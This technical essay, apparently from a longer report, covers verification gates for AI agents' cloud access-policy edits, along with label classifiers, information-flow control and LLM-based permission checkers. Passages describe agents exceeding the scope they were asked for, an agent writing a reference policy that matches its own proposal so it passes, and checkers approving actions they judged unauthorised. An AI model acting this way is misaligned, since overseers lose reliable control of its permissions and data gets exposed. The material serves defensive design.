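
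The team can now state the limit it cares about, which is that no role outside the clinic gains access to anything labelled `health`. For each such role, the gate looks for a request that satisfies this formula:

```
new and not old and label_present and label = "health"
```

Candidate B fails, because `reports/2024/patients.csv` with the label `health` is a solution. Candidate A fails too, even if no file from 2026 has that label. The formula doesn't include the files' current labels, so the solver can give any label to any name. An edit that adds access to files can therefore pass only if the policy itself tests the label. The agent could revise Candidate B in two ways:

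```
B1:  in(reports/) and not (label_present and label = "health")
B2:  in(reports/) and label_present and label = "ordinary"
```

B1 adds a rule denying access to files labelled `health`, and B2 allows access only to files labelled `ordinary`. Both pass, because a tag key has only one value per file. The team has to restrict its list of required access to files labelled `ordinary`, or both versions will fail the check that the job can still do its work.

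If the patient list has the correct label, IAM refuses the job's request under both versions. If the label is missing, the job can read the list under B1 but not under B2. According to AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, a test such as `StringEquals` is false when the request lacks the key, so neither the deny in B1 nor the allow in B2 applies.

| Label on `patients.csv` | B | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
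| `health` | allowed | refused | refused |
| none | allowed | allowed | refused |
| `ordinary`, by mistake | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The check for `health` passes B1 and B2 whatever label the file has, because the check depends only on the policy.

B2 is safer than B1, but under B2 the job fails whenever it needs an unlabelled sales report. If someone then asks an agent to fix this, an easy fix is to change `StringEquals` to `StringEqualsIfExists`, which gives the job access to every unlabelled file under `reports/`. That edit would still pass the check for `health`, so the gate needs a second check that rejects any edit adding access to unlabelled files. B2 passes the second check, while B1 and the repaired B2 fail it.

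Labels can also fail in smaller ways. Tag values are case-sensitive, so B1 would not deny access to a file labelled `Health`. The condition key doesn't work for overwriting or deleting files, so it protects the patient list only from being read. Relying on labels also means trusting every person and program allowed to change tags.

Google Cloud's *Control IAM access based on data sensitivity* describes a service that scans data and tags it by sensitivity, so that policies can use the tags. Like B2, a policy can refuse access until the first scan has run. But the service tags whole tables, database instances and storage buckets. If one patient list gave a bucket a high rating, a job limited to low-sensitivity data would also lose access to the sales reports in that bucket. AWS also supports access rules based on bucket tags, which are too coarse for the same reason.

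### How often classifiers are wrong

A company with millions of files will probably use a classifier to label them. Recall and precision measure the classifier's accuracy. Recall is the share of sensitive items that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are sensitive.

Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025), in *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, measured both on 2,061 columns from 66 real tables, which they labelled by hand. The last two columns below apply their results to a collection that contains 1,000 sensitive columns:

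| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Sensitive columns missed | Harmless columns flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DLP | 0.53 | 0.63 | 370 | about 560 |
| Microsoft Presidio | 0.52 | 0.62 | 380 | about 570 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.73 | 0.94 | 60 | about 350 |
| Qwen3 8B, then GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.86 | 140 | about 100 |

Google DLP and Presidio look for types of data, such as addresses, and treat every match as sensitive. In the other two rows, a language model first identifies the type, and then a model judges whether the column is sensitive in the context of the whole table. An organisation's address, for example, is usually harmless. These are small models, and larger ones may do better.

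A detector's accuracy also depends on the kind of data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audited 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies and found sensitive personal data on nearly 16,000 of them. It then tested four detectors on 1,773 annotated documents. Of the documents containing a US Social Security number, Presidio found 97 per cent, Google DLP 93 per cent, Amazon Comprehend 77 per cent and Microsoft Azure's service 70 per cent. Seven of the eleven types of sensitive information recorded in the audit could not be detected by any of the four.

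They relied on a team of nine human annotators instead. On two smaller collections, the annotators agreed closely but not perfectly about which documents contained sensitive data. Labelling by hand is therefore feasible for a few important folders but would be expensive for a whole company.

These errors weaken the guarantee. The solver can prove that no role outside the clinic gains access to files labelled `health`, but the proof does not cover health data that the classifier misses. B2 protects files that the classifier has not yet scanned, but if the classifier scans the patient list and labels it `ordinary`, B2 lets the job read the list.

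A classifier's misses also tend to cluster. One that doesn't support a type of data will miss every file whose only sensitive content is of that type, so a recall of 94 per cent doesn't mean that each sensitive file has a 6 per cent chance of exposure. The team should test the classifier on its own files rather than rely on a published average.

False alarms also cause problems, because the job can't read a harmless report labelled `health`, and each failure may lead to another request for an agent to widen access.

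### What a correct label leaves out

A label describes one file at one time. Some risks arise from several files together, or from what happens to the data later.

Files that are harmless separately can be sensitive when combined. Suppose `reports/2019/absences.csv` lists staff numbers and sick days, while `reports/2023/phones.csv` lists staff numbers, names and telephone extensions. A classifier might reasonably label both `ordinary`, but a job that can read both can link names to sick days by staff number. Larson and Leach left names out of their sensitive types because most names in their documents were harmless, and a name becomes a risk when it appears beside other details, such as a date of birth.

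A gate can test whether a role can read both kinds of data in a risky pair if someone has identified the pair. With 100 kinds of data, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so a team can review only the most obvious ones.

**Changed contents.** A month after the team approves Candidate B, someone may add a column of diagnoses to an old report. No policy changes, so the gate doesn't run. IAM tests label conditions at every request, so B1 and B2 would both deny access to the file once its label changed. Google Cloud's service can update its tags each time it rescans the data, but the old tag applies until then, and the update can overwrite manual corrections. AWS's *Data security and risk management* suggests using its scanner Macie to check that a bucket's contents match its classification.

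The clinic's role is allowed to read the patient list. If it saves an extract as `reports/2026/summary.csv`, the report job may be able to read the extract without either of them exceeding its permissions. S3's copy operation keeps a file's tags by default, but the caller can replace them. A program that downloads the list and uploads part of it creates a new file with whatever tags the program specifies.

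Suppose the team lets the job read customers' orders to add up sales. A later version of the job uses the same orders to choose customers for an advertising campaign. The principal, action, resource and conditions are the same for both purposes, so no formula over those variables can distinguish them.

### Tracking purposes and copies

In purpose-based access control, whether a request is allowed depends partly on the reason for it. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) traces the idea to "Hippocratic databases", which tagged data with its allowed purposes at collection and filtered queries accordingly. Byun and Li later arranged purposes in a hierarchy, so that permission for "reporting" could, for example, cover "monthly sales report".

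A solver could treat the purpose as one more variable, but the caller usually declares it, so a job can declare "reporting" and then use the data for advertising. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) instead derives a short-lived certificate from the user's current request and uses it to narrow what an agent may do. This prevents some actions that the task doesn't justify, but according to the paper, the certificate does not prove that every later use of the data fits the purpose.

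Information-flow control tracks data after someone has read it. Each piece of data has a label, and anything computed from it inherits the label. Meta (2025) describes Policy Zones, a system that applies this rule in the company's data warehouse. Restrictions on derived data must be at least as strict as those on its source. If a query reads a table labelled as messaging data and writes daily totals to another table, the second table needs the same label. The label also limits the purposes for which programs may use the data. Under this rule, the clinic's extract would inherit `health`, and B1 and B2 would deny the report job access to it.

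This protection takes a lot of engineering work because every system that handles the data has to support it. Meta (2024) reports that integration took years and that a complex requirement could involve hundreds or thousands of engineers. The early checks were too slow for its busiest systems, and several rounds of work made them ten times more efficient. Meta took on this work because, with ordinary access lists, it would have had to store the data for each purpose separately and constantly audit that separation.

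Another drawback is label creep, in which labels spread until they block harmless work. A query's output becomes restricted even if the query reads a sensitive table only incidentally. Meta's engineers can stop the spread by reclassifying an output that is no longer sensitive.

Label creep is worse for AI agents because a language model mixes everything it has read, whereas a database query shows which columns went into a result. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a model's output must, for now, carry the labels of all its inputs. If the clinic and the personnel department may read one file, and the personnel and sales departments may read another, only the personnel department may read a summary of both. A typical rule, given in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), lets an agent send data only if every recipient may read it.

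*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that reduces the spread by hiding some tool results from the model that plans the agent's actions. FIDES stores each hidden result in a variable that the planner can pass to another tool without reading it. If the planner needs a fact from the result, a separate model with no tools extracts it in a fixed format. On the AgentDojo benchmark, with suitable rules, FIDES stopped every prompt-injection attack. With GPT-4o and the rules in force, it completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent. With the rules switched off, the extra steps reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3 per cent.

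A team can also limit label creep by arranging its agents differently. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of agents on thousands of tasks. Labels spread less when agents passed data directly to each other instead of through intermediaries, and when only a few dedicated agents had the sensitive tools. Using more agents also helped, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents.

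Labels still spread under the best arrangement. The simulation used no language models, so its figures may not match real workloads, but Gregory and colleagues' conclusion follows from the rule itself. If labels can only accumulate, someone eventually has to decide that a result, such as the clinic's total number of visits, no longer needs a label, and that decision can be wrong in the same way as the original label.

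### Proofs over labels and risk scores

The risk score in He and Yu's Sovereign Assurance Boundary (SAB) adds a weighted term for data sensitivity to four others. If the data is unclassified, the uncertainty term rises, and the weights favour closer scrutiny when uncertainty is high. The score can therefore account for a missing label, unlike the check for `health`.

But a sum can hide its most important term. Suppose each term runs from 0 to 10 and all the weights are equal. These invented scores are plausible:

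| Change | Blast radius | Privilege expansion | Data sensitivity | Irreversibility | Uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate B, patient list labelled `health` | 1 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Candidate B, label missing | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 11 |
| Restart of a busy cluster | 6 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 16 |

The restart gets the highest score, although many teams would consider exposing the patient list worse. Candidate B scores low for irreversibility because He and Yu define that term by how hard the change is to roll back. An administrator can undo a policy edit in seconds, but that doesn't undo the disclosure if someone has already read the file. Engineers could increase the weight on data sensitivity, but a score would still allow some exposure of health data if the other terms were low enough.

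SAB applies rules as well as the score. In one of He and Yu's case studies, an agent proposes to export database logs that may contain customers' records. If the rules forbid agents from exporting that class of data, SAB refuses the export whatever the score.

A proof over labels sets this kind of fixed limit on permissions. It covers every request in the model, and no benefit elsewhere can offset a violation. A score guarantees nothing about any particular request, but it can rank changes using incomplete evidence, including evidence found in no policy. Neither method catches the problem if the patient list is mislabeled `ordinary`, because the proof still succeeds and the score's sensitivity term is low.

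A gate can use both. It should reject any change that fails the label checks, even if the score is low, and can then use the score to decide which of the remaining changes a person should review.

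## Ambiguous requests and wrong specifications

Before a gate can compare a proposal with a limit, someone has to turn a request into that limit. Suppose the team asked the agent to "let the report job read the reports". This could mean this year's reports, every year's reports, or only the finished reports that the job itself produces and saves under `reports/output/`. Each reading gives a different reference policy, in addition to the 2025 files that the job can already read:

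| What "the reports" means | The reference policy adds | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year's reports | `reports/2026/*` | pass | fail | fail |
| Every year's reports | `reports/*` | pass | pass | fail |
| Reports that the job produces | `reports/output/*` | fail | fail | fail |

All nine verdicts are correct relative to the reference policy, even if that policy is not what the team intended. The team chose the second reading when it set `reports/*` as the limit, perhaps without noticing the ambiguity. If it meant the first, the gate will wrongly accept Candidate B, and the solver will not detect the error.

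### The synthesis dilemma

In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers argue that ambiguity undermines the use of language models to write policies. Existing tools can compile a complete and unambiguous specification into a policy, so a language model is unnecessary. When the specification is ambiguous, there is nothing to verify the model's interpretation against. They call this the Verifiable Synthesis Paradox.

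The first half of the argument works for specifications in a formal notation but is weaker for plain English, because a sentence can be clear to people even if no compiler accepts it. A model is then useful for translating the sentence into a formula, but someone has to confirm that the two mean the same thing, and a solver can't do that.

The second half does not account for specifications that are incomplete but unambiguous. For example, the instruction "the job must be able to read everything in `reports/2025/` and `reports/2026/`, and nothing in `payroll/`" leaves open whether the job may read the 2019 reports, but a solver can still check every proposal against the parts the instruction covers. The solver would reject an empty policy and any policy that allows reads from `payroll/`. It would accept A, B and C, since C denies `payroll/*`.

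A partial specification therefore avoids the dilemma only for the requests it covers. The team still has to decide whether to allow the requests on which the remaining candidates differ, such as reading `reports/2019/layoffs.csv`.

### Examples and context

One way to fill the gap is to list requests that the policy should allow or refuse. A program can easily test a policy against such a list, but many policies fit any finite list. For example, all three candidates allow every request the job makes today.

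Models don't always write policies that satisfy the list, either. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) gave GPT-4 a set of 100 lists, each containing 35 to 180 requests and their correct outcomes. Its policies gave the right outcome for only 83.82 per cent of the listed requests. A gate would catch these errors by rerunning the list, but would miss a policy that handles every example correctly and then generalises too far. For example, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers describe a request for access to "S3 buckets for logs and backups" that could produce a policy covering any bucket with "log" or "backup" in its name.

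Information about the organisation can resolve some vague requests. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (Wessner, Meuser and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 help-desk requests about a fictional university network. "I need access to our GitLab" is vague by itself, but the requester's department determines which GitLab server they need. Given a list of users, roles, devices and services, GPT-4.1 translated 96.9 per cent of the requests correctly, and the open model Qwen3.5 122B 95.8 per cent.

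Accuracy fell as the requests became less explicit. GPT-4.1 got 94.7 per cent right when the request only implied the change, as in "gitlab is not working". The accuracy of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 72.7 per cent on fully explicit requests to 9.3 per cent on implied ones.

These results are good evidence that a capable model can look up what a request leaves out. But every request in the benchmark has one correct answer that can be determined from the records, and no staff directory would show which years of reports the team had in mind. Wessner and colleagues also require both the people responsible for the requester's group and those responsible for the service to confirm the change, rather than relying on the translation alone.

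### Asking about one concrete request

When the records don't resolve an ambiguity, the gate can prompt the user to choose. *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) describes Clarify, a tool that does this for network routers. A router applies the first rule that matches, so the effect of a new rule depends on its position in the list. GPT-4 writes the rule, and a separate analysis tool finds an input for which two possible positions give different outcomes. The user then chooses the outcome they want.

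Each answer rules out about half of the remaining places, so a new rule that overlaps with 100 existing ones would need only about seven questions. The evaluation covered only three routers and 17 questions, and the prototype can put a rule only at the top or bottom of the list. Mondal and colleagues call it a toy demonstration.

IAM ignores the order of statements, so this particular ambiguity doesn't arise there. But a solver can use the same method to choose between readings of a request. For "let the report job read the reports", it could start with a file that only the second reading allows:

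1. Should the job be able to read `reports/2019/layoffs.csv`? If so, the team means every year's reports.
2. If not, should it be able to read `reports/2026/01/sales.csv`? If so, the team means this year's reports. Otherwise, it means the reports that the job produces.

The person answers questions about files instead of reading patterns. However, the possible readings may not include what the person wants. Suppose the team wants sales reports from every year but not the file about layoffs. It will answer "no" and then "yes", and the gate will allow only this year's reports. If the solver had picked `reports/2019/sales.csv` for the first question, the team would have said "yes" and exposed the layoffs file. A gate should therefore offer "none of these" as an answer and show the person the resulting limit before applying it.

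*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, recommends asking a few questions of fixed types and recording the answers before generating any change. For a permission gate, these answers can also serve as test cases, since any later reference policy for the job should agree with them.

The gate should generate these questions itself, because agents often guess instead of asking. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of each of 69 operations tasks, ranging from precise to vague, and ran them on five combinations of a model and a coding tool. The models were DeepSeek-V4 and two smaller ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini. Among the runs in which an agent acted, 67.9 per cent did what the task required and nothing more when the request named its target exactly, compared with 8.6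 per cent when the target was vaguest.

Agents asked a question in anywhere from 1.7 per cent of runs, for DeepSeek-V4, to 44.5 per cent, for Haiku in Claude Code. They asked more often when the target was unclear, but not consistently more often when the goal was vague or a mistake could do more damage. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent a definite question to ask, such as which of several branches to delete. An agent that sees a single folder called `reports/` may not realise there is anything to ask.

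Vague requests also lead agents to collect data they don't need. In *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan et al., 2026), the specificity of the request was the strongest predictor of how far agents went beyond it when fetching private information.

### Policies written from plain language

Even after questions have settled what the team wants, a model may write the wrong policy. Vatsa, Patel and Eiers also gave GPT-4 loose English descriptions of 47 policies, 40 of which came from AWS user forums. Most of the resulting policies were incomparable with the originals, and manual inspection showed that they were too broad. When an engineer rewrote the descriptions in a rigid notation, such as `ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/`, GPT-4 got most of them right. This supports the first half of the dilemma, because a short conventional program could also translate such lines.

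Some of the most dangerous errors are omitted conditions. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) asked a model, which they identify only as Claude, to translate 372 English rules into Rego, the language of the widely used policy engine Open Policy Agent. With a single prompt, the model produced a policy that passed all their checks for 15.3 per cent of the rules. With a pipeline that extracted the parts of each rule, generated the policy and then repaired it, the figure was 50.3 per cent.

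Most of that gap arose because the single prompt yielded no policy at all for 295 of the rules. On the 77 rules for which both methods produced one, the success rates were 74.0 and 90.9 per cent. The single prompt's errors on those 77 rules included:

| What the English rule required | Rules of this kind | Policies that got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership, as in "their own records" | 5 | 3 |
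| A status, such as "pending" | 9 | 4 |
| An explicit prohibition | 8 | 5 |

The numbers are too small to give reliable rates. The errors are hard to spot because the policies still compile. If a model drops the ownership condition from "the job may read its own reports", the job can read everyone's reports. The faulty prohibitions often failed to allow the action instead of explicitly forbidding it, so an allow elsewhere could permit it, as with an implicit denial in IAM.

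More recent models rarely make syntax errors, but they still get the meaning wrong. Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reparo*, had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro infer the access rules of 228 public software projects from their code, comments and documentation. Two other models, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2, wrote test requests from the same material. People then reviewed 390 of the tests:

| Policy language | Policies that are valid | Decisions that match the tests | Reviewed tests that are correct |
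|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 100% | 98.2–99.6% | 96.9% |
| Cedar | 99.1–100% | 82.0–86.5% | 93.1% |
| Rego | 99–100% | 76.3–80.2% | 91.5% |

Faulty tests probably account for only some of the mismatches. Mostofa and colleagues attribute the differences between languages to the number of conditions involved. Most OpenFGA tests depended on one condition or none, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego tests depended on at least six.

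Even these scores may be too favourable. When a policy and a test disagreed, the system reconsidered the test first. Models that work from the same documents can also make the same mistake. Each set of tests exercised only 56 to 70 per cent of the Cedar rules.

In a smaller trial on 12 Cedar projects, removing the documentation, and with it the written explanations of intent, reduced agreement with the tests from 91.9 to 47.7 per cent. An agent that repairs the report job by reading only its code lacks similar explanations.

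### Policies explained by models

A reviewer who finds a policy hard to read might ask a model what it allows. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers tested models on 587 AWS policies, most of them variants of 41 real ones. For each policy, a model predicted the outcome of 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed. Reasoning models were right 59.1 to 67.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and Grok 3 did best.

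Each model also explained the policy in English, and a fresh session tried to rebuild the policy from the explanation alone. Grok 3 produced an equivalent policy in 93.7 per cent of cases. The lowest score among reasoning models was 36.0 per cent, apparently Claude's, even though its explanations were consistent. Models without reasoning scored between 15.4 and 45.8 per cent.

A model may be able to rebuild a policy reliably but predict its effects badly because an explanation that goes through the statements one by one may be enough for rebuilding, whereas prediction requires working out how the statements combine. Grok 3 dates from 2025, and the paper doesn't specify the version of Claude, so the strongest current models may do much better. A gate doesn't need to rely on a model's predictions, because an ordinary program can determine exactly whether a policy allows a request.

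### Showing a change to a person

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers propose a different job for the model, which is to make an exact result easier to read. Their open-source tool PolicySummarizer works in four steps:

1. It translates the policy into a formula and builds an automaton that accepts exactly the resource names the policy allows.
2. It extracts a regular expression from the automaton. The expression is exact but often unreadable.
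3. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4 in the tests, simplifies the expression.
4. The tool measures how closely the two expressions agree. If the score is below a threshold that the user has set, it discards the simplified version and shows the exact one.

In one example, a musician's policy allows access to everything and then denies all files except certain songs and lyrics. The exact expression has more than 4,000 characters. The simplified one has two short parts, one for the songs and one for the lyrics.

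The score in the fourth step comes from counting names up to a fixed length, which was 100 characters for AWS:

```
similarity = names that match both expressions
             / names that match at least one of them
```

A score of 1 means that the expressions agree on every name up to that length. PolicySummarizer can summarise a change the same way by starting from "new and not old" instead of a whole policy. For Candidate B, the summary could show the reviewer that the job gains access to everything under `reports/` except `reports/2025/`.

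Like Quacky's counts, the score gives every name equal weight. Suppose an edit opens `reports/*` and the single file `payroll/2026.csv`, and the model's summary leaves out the payroll file. With names of up to 30 characters, the summary omits one name out of about 10⁴⁰. A program that stored the score as an ordinary floating-point number would round it to 1. The summary would then meet the threshold of 1 that Vatsa, Hall and Eiers recommend for important reviews, so a gate should also compare the two counts as whole numbers or have a solver check that the expressions are equivalent.

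Across 746 policies for AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, the average score was 0.93. The tool did slightly worse at summarising newly allowed access, the task that matters most for a gate. In 340 such comparisons, the simplified expression was exact in 87.6 per cent of cases and had almost nothing in common with the correct answer in 7.4 per cent. With a threshold of 1, the reviewer would see the long expression in every inexact case, which is safe but not very helpful.

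Vatsa, Hall and Eiers also ran a user study with 41 graduate students and current or former software engineers, who reported moderate experience with AWS. In the first task, participants audited a policy in which several restrictive statements distracted from one that opened every S3 bucket. In the second, they compared two policies that looked different but allowed the same requests. They did each task first with the policy text and then with PolicySummarizer:

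| Question | Correct with the policy text | Correct with PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the policy allow? | 61% | 100% |
| Name an accessible path outside the reports bucket | 71% | 85% |
| Which paths did the change add? | 44% | 95% |
| Which paths did the change remove? | 39% | 93% |

The improvement on the second question was not statistically significant. Some of the other gains may come from seeing each policy twice. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers estimate that practice alone could have raised the last score from 39 to about 70 per cent, which is still well below 93.

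The study is strong evidence that people misjudge changes when they have only the policy text, since more than half of the participants saw additions or removals that didn't exist. It is weaker evidence for the summaries, because the correct answer to both questions about the change was "none", and participants could have got that answer from a solver's verdict of "equivalent". The study also didn't ask anyone to decide whether a real expansion was acceptable, which is the decision a gate leaves to its reviewers.

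### Testing the specification

A readable summary helps people catch a wrong policy, but the reference policy can be wrong too. Some faults make every proposal pass. The simplest is an upper limit that allows everything, perhaps because someone left a template unfinished. Similarly, if the list of required access is empty, every proposal satisfies the lower limit, even one that allows nothing.

A contradiction can do the same. Suppose the team wants to keep the job out of two folders and writes this description of the requests that a proposal must not allow:

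```
in(payroll/) and in(customers/)
```

The rule should join the two prefixes with "or" instead of "and". No file name starts with both prefixes, so no proposal can violate the rule, and even a policy that opens the whole bucket passes. The gate can detect that a rule protects nothing by using the solver to check whether any request fits its description.

Other contradictions block every proposal. If the reference policy allows only the 2025 reports but the list of required access includes 2026, no policy can satisfy both. The solver finds the conflict by searching for a required request that the reference policy doesn't allow. This check is worth running whenever the reference policy or the list changes, because otherwise the agent may keep revising a repair that can't succeed.

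A specification copied from the proposal is harder to detect. If an agent writes both, it may produce Candidate C and then a reference policy with the same statements. The proposal passes the comparison because no policy allows more than itself. The gate can't simply reject every proposal that matches the reference policy, since a legitimate one such as Candidate B can match it too. It is more reliable to have someone other than the agent set the reference policy before the agent proposes anything.

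Tests can have the same problem. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy generate their tests from the same extracted parts as the policy, so if the extraction loses the word "own", the policy and its tests can both be wrong and still agree. They plan to separate the two. One existing check does use the original sentence. It looks for phrases such as "their own" and sends the policy back for repair if it lacks a matching condition. This eliminated the missing ownership and status conditions in their evaluation, but it can only find wording that someone has anticipated.

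A team can also test a specification with policies whose correct verdict it knows. For the report job, Candidate A should pass. Candidate C, an empty policy, a policy that opens the whole bucket, and the edit that overwrites 2025 with 2026 should fail. If any of those four passes, the specification is too weak. The unfinished template and the rule with the wrong "and" would both fail this test. But no set of test policies would reveal that the team had forgotten about `reports/2019/layoffs.csv`, or about a patient list that nobody has labelled.

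Language models can help find such gaps. *Sketch-based Access Control* (2026) presents an interface in which a model checks written rules for conflicts, missing defaults and ambiguous wording that affects decisions. For example, permission to control a thermostat may or may not include changing its schedule. A solver could then check whether two suggested readings lead to different decisions, so that people only have to answer questions that affect access.

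### Permission checkers that use a language model

Several coding agents now use a second language model to decide whether an action is within the user's request. These permission checkers cover far more than policy edits and replace many of the prompts that would otherwise interrupt the user. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Max.

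The agents carried out 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, from a benchmark that deliberately leaves the scope vague. The checkers approved 54 to 93 per cent of the actions that went beyond the intended scope and blocked 10 to 37 per cent of legitimate actions. There was no significant evidence that they could distinguish legitimate actions from those that went too far.

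Most of the out-of-scope actions resulted from missing information. Of the 143 actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say that it should delete only the user's own files, a rule no checker could have inferred with certainty.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated its scope, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to `alex` and to the `auth` component. They replayed the same actions:

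| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request → stated scope | Legitimate actions blocked: original request → stated scope |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Using a stronger model did not have this effect. With the original requests, Codex approved 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, up from 77, and Qwen Code approved 26 of 35, up from 25. Claude Code's errors fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to give a verdict in the second stage of the check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

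The stated scope also changed what the agents tried to do. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Stating the scope first may therefore prevent more problems than any later check.

These are best-case results, because Yang and colleagues took the scope statements from the benchmark's answer key and didn't test incomplete or wrong ones. A real team would have to work out the correct scope itself.

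Two more studies found that explicit information helps. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested models that classify agents' actions against written rules. Adding examples near the boundary of each rule helped Perplexity's Decider v1.2 catch 98.5 per cent of violations, up from 86.4 per cent, and cut its false alarm rate from 1.12 to 0.37 per cent.

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten leading models would act on instructions from people without the necessary authority, using 135 pairs of scenarios. The models handled both scenarios in a pair correctly 5.8 per cent of the time. This rose to 49 per cent when they were given the source of each piece of text and the user's permissions, but they still failed on 37 per cent of the authorised requests. Siu and colleagues conclude that authorisation checks belong in the software around the model.

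A model can also detect that an action exceeds a limit and still approve it. In one of the replays with a stated scope, Codex's checker rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, but approved 16 of them. Its explanations for 15 of the 16 mentioned that the action was small, contained or reversible.

Once the scope is this explicit, an ordinary program can often enforce it. The sentence about `alex` consists of three exact tests, on the environment, the owner and the component. For an edit to an IAM policy, a gate can write such tests into the reference policy and use the solver to check the edit against that policy. A model-based checker is more useful for actions such as shell commands, whose effects are much harder to express as a formula.
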